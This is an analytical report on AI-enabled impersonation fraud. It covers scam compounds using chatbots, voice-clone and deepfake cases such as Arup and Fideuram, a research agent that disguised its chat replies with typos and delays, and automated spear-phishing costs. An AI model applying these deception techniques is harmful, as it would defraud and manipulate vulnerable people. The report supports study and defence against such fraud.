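# AI-Enabled Impersonation in Fraud and Manipulation

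## How impersonation fraud works and where AI enters it

Impersonation fraud is the crime of obtaining money, data or access by posing as someone else. The fraudster may pose as a particular person, such as the target's daughter or boss, as an institution, such as a bank or police force, or as an invented person. The fraudster also uses a pretext, a false story that gives the target a reason to comply. According to INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), the fraud that member countries most often report to INTERPOL is business email compromise, in which a fraudster sends a message as an executive or supplier and tricks a firm into sending money to the wrong account.

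Impersonation fraud does not need AI. Romance fraud is among the oldest deceptions on record, and by the early 2020s criminal groups in Southeast Asia were running impersonation scams from office compounds with personnel departments, training courses and written scripts. Criminals added generative AI (software that produces text, sound, images or video on request) to an industry that already worked.

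### Whom the fraudster pretends to be

Suppose a man gets a call from a stranger who sounds exactly like his son. The caller says he has hit a cyclist and a lawyer wants payment within the hour. Because the man has a real son he can reach by telephone, he can hang up and call his son's usual number. He can also ask the caller for a word the family agreed on beforehand. Calling the son's usual number is an example of out-of-band verification, which means confirming a request over a separate channel that the requester did not supply.

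The caller might instead claim to be from the fraud department of the man's bank and ask him to move his savings to a "safe account". He has never spoken to anyone there, so copying an employee's voice would add nothing. He believes the caller because the bank's number appears on his screen and the caller knows his address. He can still ring the number printed on his bank card, but much of the defence depends on institutions. The bank can authenticate its messages and hold suspicious payments, and phone companies can block forged caller numbers.

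Suppose instead that a woman meets "Daniel", a widowed marine engineer, on a dating site, and after two months he mentions a trading platform that he says has made him money. Calling back doesn't help, because no real Daniel exists and every way of contacting him leads to the fraudster. She has to check something other than his identity, such as whether a financial regulator has any record of the platform. The dating site may be able to do more than she can, by checking whether the account belongs to a live person with genuine identity documents.

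INTERPOL's definition of impersonation fraud covers only cases where the fraudster poses as a person or institution with whom the victim has, or could have, a real relationship. Under INTERPOL's categories, Daniel's case is romance-baiting, a scam in which the fraudster builds an intimate relationship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment, so counts of impersonation fraud that use this definition exclude cases like his. But criminals do not keep to these categories. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes one network, very probably in Cambodia, whose members used ChatGPT while posing as lovers, investment experts, gambling platforms and the police.

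### Why a voice or a face counted as proof

People accepted a familiar voice as proof of identity because it was easy to recognise and hard to copy. A mother recognises her daughter on the telephone within a second, and until recently almost nobody could have imitated the daughter well enough to fool her. Unlike a password, a voice is not secret, and people give out samples of it whenever they post a video of themselves talking. Software can now make a voice clone (synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person) from a short recording, so recognising a voice proves much less than it used to.

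People also drop their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know, according to the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun, cited in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026). The article's main case is a mother in Martinez, California. A man rang to say that a drug cartel had her daughter, who was in fact at work. He played only a few sentences of what sounded like the daughter sobbing, then gave the mother orders himself for five hours while she wired money to Mexico.

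Familiar faces also helped deceive a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong in 2024. He suspected that a payment request was phishing, a deceptive message designed to extract something from its recipient, but put the doubt aside when he saw and heard people he took for colleagues on a video call. They were all deepfakes, synthetic images and voices of real people. Institutions relied on the same kind of evidence. Khan writes in *AI threats on the horizon* that compliance staff, who check customers for banks and similar firms, assumed for decades that they could authenticate documents and treat human contact as a sign of legitimacy.

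### What the software contributes

A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and keep to a role. Given a few facts about a person, it can write them a letter, in Portuguese if needed, or reply to a chat message in the tone of the conversation so far. It need not feel anything to sound kind. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) points out that training instils the statistical patterns of language associated with empathy and trustworthiness. A fraudster who uses a language model has less typing and translating to do and needs less tact.

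A speech synthesiser turns written words into audio. Older ones had a stock voice, but current ones can use a recording of a particular person to produce new sentences in that person's voice. Related software lays one person's face over another's during a video call. A person or a language model still has to decide what the voice will say, and if the target can talk back, the replies have to come fast enough to pass for conversation.

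An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take actions such as searching the web, sending a message, waiting, reading the reply and choosing the next step. Gressel and colleagues built one to text volunteers on WhatsApp for a week. The model needed a lot of surrounding software, because its instant replies, flawless paragraphs and failure to write first would otherwise have exposed it. Each morning, one module assembled fresh instructions from an invented life story, the day's agenda and summaries of earlier chats. Another module composed the replies, and a further stage split them into short messages, added small typos and delayed them. After a long silence, the program checked whether the volunteer had already said goodnight and, if not, sent a light message to restart the chat. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both long since superseded.

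How far criminals have got with AI agents is less clear than some official statements suggest. INTERPOL states that agents can now plan and carry out entire fraud schemes, but it describes extortion after a break-in, from stolen credentials to a ransom note, and gives one example in a footnote. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more detail on a suspected Russian espionage group that used the company's Claude models. The group's automated workflows compiled target lists from public sources, registered web domains, sent phishing emails and monitored for compromised accounts, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results.

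### One fraud from first message to cash-out

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) divides a fraud into six stages, based on UK fraud law and past incidents: planning, reconnaissance, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling. OpenAI uses three stages, which it calls "ping" (the cold approach), "zing" (stirring up enthusiasm or panic) and "sting" (taking the money). Romance-baiting, the kind of fraud Daniel worked in, is a good example to follow through the stages because it is slow and insiders have talked about it. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking.

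The fraud starts with a message to a stranger, often a text that seems to have reached the wrong number. Workers send these messages in bulk and screen the people who reply. One survivor of a compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, recalled having to find out a target's age, job, city, family background, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations, before the team decided whether to continue. Operators dropped people who had little money, replied slowly or remained suspicious, because each target they kept would take weeks of someone's time.

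AI can do some of that sorting before the first contact. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a member of a Russian-speaking forum used Claude to find hacking targets by analyzing people's browsing patterns and building profiles that ranked their interests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance-baiting network that targeted American men in their forties in the medical professions and first contacted them by replying to their posts about golf.

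Romance-baiters get most of their facts by asking their targets, but spear phishers, who tailor a deceptive message to its recipient, must do their research first, which used to be slow. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) timed themselves doing the work manually for four targets. Finding the facts took over 23 minutes per person, and writing the email took another ten. Their automated tool, using 2024 models, did both for about four cents, and its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The study's participants were volunteers who had told the researchers their university and field, which made them easier to find than people known only by name.

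To approach victims, workers once depended on scripts and whatever languages they knew. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to translate messages into Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish and other languages, polish drafts to suit the character they were playing, and suggest replies to victims' messages, which they pasted in. A smaller number of insiders described trials in which a model varied the opening "wrong number" texts.

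Workers in scam compounds registered social-media accounts with purchased identities, which cost $70 to $100 each, and played characters with plausible lives. One played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, which the worker's employers had chosen because most men would not ask about it. Video calls were always the difficult part. Compounds could put a stand-in on camera, and they now routinely use face-swapping software for a brief call meant to convince the target that the character is real.

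Workers then build the victim's trust through daily messages over a long period. In one division of about 300 people that the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and this trust-building. Because the work is done in text and follows playbooks, it is the obvious place to use a language model. Some operations were testing a set-up in which one worker answers several victims at once with a model's help, though no insider reported software that ran the whole relationship.

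Senior staff handle the request for money. They bring the victim onto a fake trading platform, allow a few small withdrawals to build confidence, then press for larger sums and invent fees when the victim tries to leave. AI has helped produce the fake materials. OpenAI found the Cambodian network using ChatGPT to make fake trading screens, passports and legal notices. But such materials were already cheap. A worker from Sihanoukville in Cambodia had heard that a copy of an investment site, including its source code, cost little over $200 on the shopping platform Taobao. Syndicates will not let software handle the conversation about money, in which one mistake can waste weeks of preparation. In a fake kidnapping, this stage takes hours, and the victim is persuaded by time pressure rather than the affection used in the slower scam. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) divides AI-assisted fraud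 into eight stages and treats this pressure as a separate stage, "decision compression", immediately before the extraction of money.

Cashing out means moving the stolen money through accounts or cryptocurrency until nobody can recover it. Criminals have long used "mules", people who lend or sell their bank accounts. *Cyber-Enabled Fraud*, a paper by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, notes that more and more schemes include laundering from the outset. AI can help criminals pass identity checks at this stage. In one securities fraud described in FATF's 2025 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, the perpetrators used deepfakes to get cryptocurrency wallets past the provider's customer checks. The same paper also describes AI agents that recruit mules and spread small payments across hundreds of accounts, but it presents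 these as scenarios and says only that "several" come from real cases, without identifying which.

Across these stages, AI mostly saves labour and seems to add little criminal know-how. Mai and colleagues asked fourteen language models questions about fraud and mostly got refusals or generic material. In October 2025, an OpenAI investigator called most of the scam activity his team sees "prosaic". OpenAI finds that scammers use AI to write faster, translate more and automate routine tasks within methods they already had.

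### Quality, cost and fit

AI can change impersonation fraud in three ways, which can happen separately but are often lumped together as "AI-powered scams". A fake can become more convincing, as when a cloned voice fools a mother who would have caught an impressionist. It can become cheaper without becoming more convincing, as when a model translates a script that a bilingual worker used to translate. It can also be tailored more closely to its target. Heiding and colleagues grade phishing emails on three levels of tailoring: a generic notice about a gift card, an email that reflects where the recipient works or studies, and an email that draws on the recipient's latest projects and collaborators.

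The distinction between quality, cost and fit matters when interpreting evidence. A listening test in which people mistake clones for real speech measures quality, but doesn't show whether any criminal would find the clone worth making. A price of four cents per email is evidence only about cost. Quality and fit also weaken different defences. A convincing imitation fools people who rely on recognition, whereas a message tailored to its target gets around the old advice to distrust messages that could have gone to anyone. Tailoring also weakens filters that look for the same text in thousands of inboxes.

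In this field, "at scale" means reaching many targets and treating each one individually, with little labour per target. Sending one identical message to millions was never difficult. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked, from targeted ones, which take effort for each person. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they have to pick victims of well above average value. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally let an attacker into the owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues from the same premise that financially motivated attackers must profit on average, so they need either scalable attacks or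 an efficient way of finding viable victims.

Suppose, for illustration, that one target in a thousand pays and that a fraudster's labour costs $10 an hour. At 34 minutes each, a thousand tailored emails cost about $5,670. The one victim who pays must yield more than that for the fraudster to profit, so only well-off targets are worth pursuing. If the research becomes nearly free and each email costs four cents, the thousand cost $40, and nearly everyone is worth targeting.

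The sum covers only the opening message. Scammers must still hold a conversation with anyone who replies and supply a mule account to receive any payment. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to automating the conversations as well, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

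## Three views of how much AI changes impersonation

The importance of a four-cent tailored email depends on what limited fraudsters before they could buy one. The cheap-tailoring view is that they lacked skilled labour, so AI will turn targeted fraud into mass fraud. The bottleneck view is that fraud was already an industry that made money from crude methods, and that its main limits are finding people who will hand over money and then moving it. The institutional view is that the quality of a fake matters little where payments and logins never depend on recognising a voice, face or writing style.

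### Cheap tailoring: labour was the obstacle

The first premise is that people respond more often to a tailored message than to a generic one. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, found that automated tailoring nearly tripled the click rate, the share of delivered messages whose link the recipient opened. But tailoring took work, so fraudsters sent most people generic messages. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, classed spear phishing as an attack that does not scale.

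A language model now does that research for a few cents. Czybik and colleagues describe a "middle ground" between broadcast attacks and ones that take weeks to prepare, and expect it to suit criminals who care more about how many victims they get than who the victims are. They do not claim that the results match an expert's. An article in Lawfare makes the bolder claim that automation eliminates "the long-standing trade-off between quality and economy".

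The last premise is that nobody can easily withhold the tools. Czybik and colleagues needed only a single graphics processor and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. If all the premises hold, AI makes it worthwhile to attack people who would not have justified half an hour of a fraudster's time.

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, extended the argument from the first message to the conversation that follows. They started from Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, which argued that scammers kept sending absurd emails about a Nigerian fortune because the absurdity saved labour. Sensible people deleted the email, so the scammer spent his time only on the few who might pay. Schneier and Raghavan argued that a scammer whose software does the talking no longer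 minds wasted conversations, so he can replace the absurd story with a subtler one that many more people will believe.

Gressel and colleagues supply the best evidence for this extension, since most of the staff in the scam division they mapped did nothing but chat. They add another motive for automating, since running a language model doesn't require a compound that police can raid. But they also say syndicates might not switch, because the present system makes plenty of money and a gang may be unable to reorganise quickly. As of their last interviews, in 2025, the full automation that Schneier and Raghavan expected had not reached those compounds.

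Researchers who emphasize how cheaply AI can tailor messages have softened their position on who gains most. In 2024, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues wrote that language models raise attackers' incentives "far more than they benefit defenders". The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), says that attackers may have the advantage in the near term. A company has to buy a detector, change its policies and persuade staff to trust the tool, while a criminal can start without any of these steps. The researchers also concede that their profit estimates leave out the time needed to turn a click into money, and that profits may shrink as people adapt.

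### Bottlenecks: the money is hard to move

The bottleneck view starts from that missing step between the click and the money. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argued that a stolen bank password is worth very little. A US rule called Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50, and most banks refund the whole loss. If a thief with a password could easily send money irreversibly and without trace, any customer could do the same to her own account, report a theft and collect the refund. Banks could not afford to offer refunds if this were possible, so Florêncio and Herley conclude that banks must be able to reverse transfers that require only a password.

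The thief therefore needs a mule. In Florêncio and Herley's example, he moves $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 onward through a service such as Western Union, which will not reverse the payment. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes $9,000 back from the mule, who ends up $8,100 poorer. Mules are scarce because a mule's account can rarely be used for more than a transfer or two. They cite a Cisco estimate that stolen logins may outnumber the available mule capacity by as much as 10,000 to one. On those figures, a better phishing email only gives criminals more logins they cannot use.

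This reasoning fits some kinds of impersonation much better than others. Florêncio and Herley confined it to thefts from US consumers' bank accounts, and wrote before cryptocurrency became a common way to move stolen money. More importantly, many impersonators don't use passwords at all. The mother in Martinez who thought a cartel had her daughter wired the money to Mexico herself. Like a mule, she sent an irreversible payment in her own name because she believed a false story. A fraudster who can persuade victims to do that needs mules less, and his persuasiveness matters more.

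The bottleneck view also rests on the difficulty of finding people who will pay. Suppose one person in 10,000 would yield a profit, and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. By Herley's calculation, the attacker must find a visible trait 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. A person's workplace or recent publications are unlikely to provide such a trait. But cheap tailoring weakens this limit, because an attacker who spends cents on each target can afford to fail thousands of times.

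In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) make the case with newer evidence from criminal forums. From an archive of more than 100 million forum and chat-channel posts, they selected 97,895 threads with some connection to AI, all started after the release of ChatGPT, and analysed about 3,200 closely. They later extended the sample to July 2026. They treat cybercriminals as owners of small technology start-ups with little capital and many competitors. These criminals already rely on ready-made scripts and website templates, so software that writes code or text solves a problem that seldom held them back. Much of the difficulty lies in administration, cashing out and managing customers.

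Hughes and colleagues also found signs that automation drives potential victims away. Forum members who sell faked romantic or sexual attention complained that these people now talk to companion chatbots instead, or have grown suspicious of anything that looks automated. One adviser told a seller to emphasise that the woman in his pictures was real, and to charge more. Even after AI coding tools became routine on the forums in 2026, members described taking low-paid manual jobs to top up their income from fraud. The researchers advise policymakers not to panic.

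For impersonation, though, their concessions matter as much as their main finding. They are firmest in ruling out a major disruption of hacking, but they name "social frauds" and the writing of approach emails among the areas where AI has made a real difference. They could read only forums that anyone may join, and they suspect that corporate fraud with cloned voices and faces is carried out by more professional groups.

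Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, counted references to AI in nine fraud communities on Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web. Of 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI, 682 were on the hacking board and only eight were on the boards for attacking banks and laundering money. Those two boards are small, but they would have had about 180 mentions if their members had mentioned AI as often as the hackers did. Posts about laundering also drew more replies than posts on any other subject, which Sundriyal and colleagues think is because laundering is complex.

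This is consistent with AI helping little with cash-out, but a count of mentions doesn't measure what people do, and launderers have no reason to advertise a method that works. Much of the fraud discussion on Dread is also about stolen cards and forged documents, and a gang that clones voices might never post there.

### Institutions: recognition need not count as proof

On the institutional view, an impersonator gains nothing until somebody releases money, data or access. If the rule for releasing it requires something an imitation cannot supply, such as a physical card or a code from the account holder's own phone, a perfect voice clone works no better than a poor one. Whether an institution adopts such a rule depends largely on who would bear the loss without it. The premises of this view come mostly from people who also hold one of the other two.

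Florêncio and Herley explain banks' incentives. Banks readily promise refunds for transfers they can reverse, but ask for more evidence before making payments they cannot. A cash machine requires both the card and the PIN, in front of a camera, and a cashier's cheque requires the customer to appear in person, show identification and sign. Florêncio and Herley also list thefts from small organisations in which banks recovered much of the money, including $1.8 million of the $2 million stolen from a company called Global Title Services. The final loss depended on how much the bank could still reverse, regardless of how the thieves got in.

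Czybik and colleagues take the cheap-tailoring view of the attack and the institutional view of the defence. After the university's email filter let nearly all their messages through, they concluded that technical controls are "the most reliable and scalable protection". They recommend multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and limits on what each account can access. They assume some people will always click, so they want to limit the damage when that happens.

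But most such checks establish who is paying, not why. If the mother in Martinez had gone to a bank counter, she would have passed every test, because she was the real customer, had genuine identification and wanted the payment to go through. Refund rules for unauthorised transfers don't obviously help someone who authorised the transfer herself. Under the institutional view, cases like hers require other rules, such as delaying unusual payments or verifying requests through a separate channel. At Arup, a requirement to ring a colleague's known number before paying could have exposed the fraud without anyone having to spot a deepfake.

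Firms can also end up relying on recognition again when they make exceptions. A firm that requires a code from an employee's phone needs some procedure for an employee who has lost the phone. If that procedure is a call to a helpful colleague in the IT department, an impersonator can again benefit from a cloned voice.

### Where the views fit together

All three views can be true of the same gang. Suppose AI triples the number of people who reply to a gang's messages, but the gang's money mules can still handle only ten payments a week. The gang will still defraud ten people a week, but it can pick the ten richest from a longer list, so the average loss rises. If banks then start holding large first payments to unfamiliar accounts for a day, the gang's income falls, however good its messages are.

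Under some conditions, the theory behind the bottleneck view implies the cheap-tailoring conclusion. If AI brings the cost per target close to zero and victims send the money themselves, little in Herley's argument rules out mass spear phishing. In business email compromise, however, a fraudster with a convincing message may still need a bank account that can receive a large transfer and be emptied before anyone notices. The most accurate view may therefore differ from one type of fraud to another.

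### The questions on which they part

The views lead to different expectations on five questions that evidence can address.

| Question | Cheap tailoring | Bottlenecks | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large are the losses due to AI? | Large and rising, with more victims of modest means | Small beside the losses that fraud already caused | High where payments are quick and final, low where banks can stop or reverse them |
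| Does tailoring raise response? | Yes, even when software does all of it | Perhaps, but few of the extra responses end in theft | Perhaps, but a response alone should not release money or access |
| Can software hold the conversation? | Yes, and it will replace workers as it gets cheaper | It helps, but cheap workers and saturated markets reduce the gain | Possibly, but talk cannot satisfy a well-designed check |
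| What limits an attacker? | Skilled labour, until AI supplied it | Mules, cash-out and the supply of people who will pay | The proof that banks and employers demand |
| Which defence works? | Better filters, training on tailored messages, less personal data online | Action against mules, launderers and criminal markets | Multi-factor logins, call-backs, payment delays and rules on who bears the loss |

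Total losses are a poor test because they could rise under any of the three views. Who lost the money and how they lost it are more informative. Many new victims with small savings would favour the view that AI matters because it makes scams cheap to tailor, while a steady number of victims with larger losses would suggest that criminals lack the means to move more payments. If losses differ sharply between payment systems whose users receive equally convincing fakes, institutions probably account for the difference.

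Experiments on tailored emails usually end when the recipient clicks. They can show that tailoring gets more clicks, but not that it leads to more money being stolen, so Heiding and colleagues had to borrow a conversion rate from online marketing. Tests of conversation have a similar gap if the software wins someone's trust but never asks for a payment.

The disagreement affects which defences to fund. Heiding and colleagues favour AI filters and training tailored to each user's weaknesses, and suggest that people delete online details that are useful to attackers but not to themselves. Sundriyal and colleagues offer their map of Dread as a guide for police, and found that the 8.8% of accounts active in three or more stages of fraud wrote 48.4% of the posts and comments. A bank that took the institutional view would spend first on its own payment rules, because it can change them without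 catching criminals or teaching customers to recognise fakes.

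## What reported losses and known cases show

In April 2026 the FBI published its first count of fraud complaints involving AI. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports from victims of online crime, most of them in the United States. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints that IC3 received in 2025 were "AI Related". Those complainants reported losing $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total for all complaints.

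### Losses per complaint

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. Most of this gap exists because investment scams, which take far more from each victim than most other frauds, make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Without investment scams, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints, a difference of roughly 10%.

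The FBI's breakdown by crime type covers only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints. The $14,500 average therefore includes nearly 8,900 complaints with no listed type, which averaged about $10,700. If we leave out complaints without a listed type, the averages rise to $18,200 and $16,700 but still differ by about a tenth.

| Type of fraud | All losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI-related |
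|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% | $118,500 | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% | $123,000 | $224,100 |
| Tech and customer support | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% | $44,700 | $33,900 |
| Romance and family emergency | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% | $40,100 | $30,400 |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% | $24,600 | $27,200 |
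| All complaints | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% | $20,700 | $39,900 |

The $632 million in investment losses comes from 4,356 complaints. Business email compromise had only 135 AI-related complaints, so a few large thefts could explain its high average. Victims of romance and tech-support fraud lost about a quarter less than usual when their complaint was AI-related. These rows show no clear general tendency for AI to increase the amount a fraudster takes from each victim. But AI could still increase the number of people who fall for a scam, which average losses wouldn't show.

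People who gave their age as 60 or over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and suffered 39% of the losses, about $112,000 each on average. One would expect smaller losses if AI had mainly exposed people of modest means to fraud, as the cheap-tailoring view predicts. But an average can hide many small losses, and people who lose $200 may not file a complaint.

### What puts a complaint in the category

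The FBI's "AI Related" label means that the information reported in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add such labels, which the FBI calls descriptors, alongside the crime type. The $893 million is therefore the money lost by people whose complaints mentioned AI, which could be more or less than the money lost to fraudsters who used it.

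Many victims can't tell whether AI was used, because a message translated by a language model looks like any other. The FBI suggests that many victims of investment scams don't realise AI may have played a part. The losses that involved AI without victims knowing could be very large. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, which the FBI attributes largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. If most scam compounds use ChatGPT as routinely as the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed, AI had some part in most of those losses.

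Even a perfect count of frauds in which criminals used AI would not show how much AI added to the losses. The scam compounds made money from written scripts before they had ChatGPT, and a worker who now translates with it might have found the same victim without it. Measuring AI's effect would require knowing how much the same gangs would have stolen without it, and victims' complaints don't contain that information.

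Complaints could also be counted as AI-related when the fraud didn't involve AI. A father might write that the caller "must have used AI" to copy his son's voice when the voice belonged to a tearful accomplice. A woman might mention AI only because a chatbot warned her about a fake trading site. The analysts may well catch some of these errors.

Investment schemes that advertise AI are a bigger worry. Suppose a website promises that its "AI trading bot" will double a customer's savings, and then the owners vanish with the money. The victim's complaint will mention the bot, even though it may never have existed. The FBI's tables don't separate such schemes from those in which fraudsters used AI to write messages or fake a celebrity's endorsement. Since investment scams account for 71% of AI-related losses, the total could be substantially overstated. If half of those investment losses came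 from schemes that merely advertised AI, excluding them would reduce the total from $893 million to about $577 million. If all of them did, the total would be $261 million.

For this reason the FBI's $893 million figure doesn't establish a minimum, although SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". The true amount is probably higher, though, given how widely scammers use language models.

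Complaints that refer to cryptocurrency account for 83% of AI-related losses, compared with 54% of all losses. This label also requires only a reference in the complaint, but the higher share still fits the idea that persuasion earns fraudsters the most when victims can make payments that no bank will reverse.

### From $893 million to $6.3 billion

The July 2026 update of the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates the true cost of AI-enabled crime in 2025 at $6.3 billion, far more than the $893 million reported. It multiplies the reported losses by about 7.1 (1 divided by 0.14), because a 2017 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that about 14% of fraud victims report to law enforcement.

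The Federation is right that most victims never report, but the multiplier treats the share of victims who report as if it were the share of losses reported. If 14 out of 100 victims report losing $40,000 each, the reported total is $560,000. If the other 86 lost $2,000 each, they lost another $172,000, and the true total is 1.3 times the reported one. A multiplier of 7.1 is correct only if victims who don't report lose as much on average as those who do, and people seem more likely to go to the police over their retirement savings than over $200.

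Other errors could make the estimate too low. The survey counts people who told only the local police as having reported, but the FBI's figures omit them, so the share of victims who reach IC3 may be well below 14%. The Federation calls its multiplier of 7.1 conservative because some studies find reporting rates of 4–5%, which would imply multipliers of 20 to 25 and an AI estimate of $18 billion to $22 billion. Because the choice of survey can more than triple the result, the method gives only a weak measure of actual losses.

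The survey is also old and covered individuals, but the Federation applies the same multiplier to business email compromise, turning $3 billion of losses into an estimated $21.6 billion. A firm that has lost $120,000 has different reasons to report or stay silent than a pensioner who has lost $500. The FBI's AI category also has flaws besides underreporting. If it includes a complaint only because the scheme advertised a trading bot, applying the multiplier counts that mistaken loss seven times.

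The Consumer Federation of America's press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) makes another error. It describes AI-enabled fraud as having "added another $6.3 billion" to the national total, but the $6.3 billion is already part of the $148 billion, because the FBI applies the AI label to complaints it has already counted under categories such as investment and romance. The release also reports that the estimated true cost rose by nearly 26% in a year. This increase only reflects the rise in the FBI's own figure, since the Federation used the same multiplier for both years.

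### Which losses have grown

The AI label is too new to show a trend. But the FBI has figures for each type of fraud going back to 2023, early in the spread of ChatGPT and similar tools, and these allow a rough test of what the three views predict.

| Type of fraud | Losses, 2023 | Losses, 2025 | Complaints, 2023 | Complaints, 2025 | Average loss, 2023 | Average loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
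| Investment | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | 39,570 | 72,984 | $115,500 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | 21,489 | 24,768 | $137,100 | $123,000 |
| Tech and customer support | $0.92 billion | $2.13 billion | 37,560 | 47,794 | $24,600 | $44,700 |
| Romance and family emergency | $0.65 billion | $0.93 billion | 17,823 | 23,159 | $36,600 | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | $0.39 billion | $0.80 billion | 14,190 | 32,424 | $27,800 | $24,600 |

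Losses to business email compromise barely moved. This counts against the view that better fakes drive losses, because a cloned voice or a well-imitated writing style ought to help most when a fraudster poses as a particular executive. One explanation is that firms usually pay by bank transfer, and banks can stop some transfers after the victim has sent them. In 2025 IC3 asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 incidents and saved $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. In earlier years most such incidents were business email compromises.

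Reported losses from investment scams and government impersonation grew quickly, almost entirely because more people complained. The average loss hardly changed in investment scams and fell slightly in government impersonation. If a shortage of money mules were limiting these criminals, we would expect them to take more from each of a steady number of victims, so on this point the figures support the view that scams grew because they became easier to tailor. In tech-support scams, by contrast, complaints rose 27% and the average loss rose 81%.

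None of this isolates the effect of AI. Criminals may have recruited more workers, cryptocurrency became easier to buy, and victims may have become more willing to report fraud. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, notes that the Federal Trade Commission also found investment scams to be the costliest category in 2025, at $7.9 billion. This agreement makes it less likely that investment fraud tops the FBI's list because of how IC3 sorts complaints, but neither agency can tell how many of those victims would have recognised a clumsier message as a scam.

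### The Fideuram transfers

IC3's figures are also a poor measure of fraud outside the United States. IC3 received 918 complaints from Italy in 2025. In February 2026, an Italian bank lost €95 million ($108 million) to a single fraud, more than three times the AI-related losses to business email compromise that the FBI counted for 2025.

*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) uses a seizure decree issued by a Milan court to reconstruct a fraud against Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. On 23 February 2026, Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message from someone who claimed to be Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The message did not come from the number Molesini knew as Messina's, but the sender's tone and references were familiar. The impersonator wrote that Intesa was urgently buying a foreign bank and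 that the money had to pass through Fideuram to prevent a leak.

A man posing as Paolo Nastasi, a real lawyer at A&O Shearman, then contacted Molesini. He asked Molesini to sign a confidentiality agreement and sent him a power of attorney that appeared to bear the signatures of Intesa's top managers. Eleven payment instructions followed on the law firm's headed paper. *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (il Giornale, 2026), which retells Corriere della Sera's account, also reports a telephone call that used an AI clone of Nastasi's voice. Molesini knew Nastasi and believed the voice was his.

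The fraudsters had also prepared Dario Tramarin, Fideuram's head of finance, who would make the payments. Someone posing as the chief executive sent him a WhatsApp message telling him to expect a request from Molesini for urgent and confidential transfers. The request then came from the real Molesini, so even a perfect ability to recognise cloned voices would not have helped Tramarin. Either man could have uncovered the deception by calling Messina's usual number.

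Fideuram sent the first payment, of €4.98 million, the same day to a Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI. On 24 February it sent six more to other Portuguese companies; by subtraction, these came to about €47.6 million. On 25 February it sent four payments totalling €42.6 million to a company account at the Bank of China in Hong Kong. That day Banco BPI warned Fideuram that the transfers looked suspicious, and the fraud collapsed.

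Fideuram recovered all the money it had sent to Hong Kong. Of the roughly €52.6 million it had sent earlier to Portugal, the authorities blocked €13.1 million that was still at Banco BPI. The other three quarters had already moved through foreign accounts and payment companies to cryptocurrency platforms. The same deception produced both sets of payments, and how much Fideuram recovered depended on how far the money had moved by the time somebody raised the alarm.

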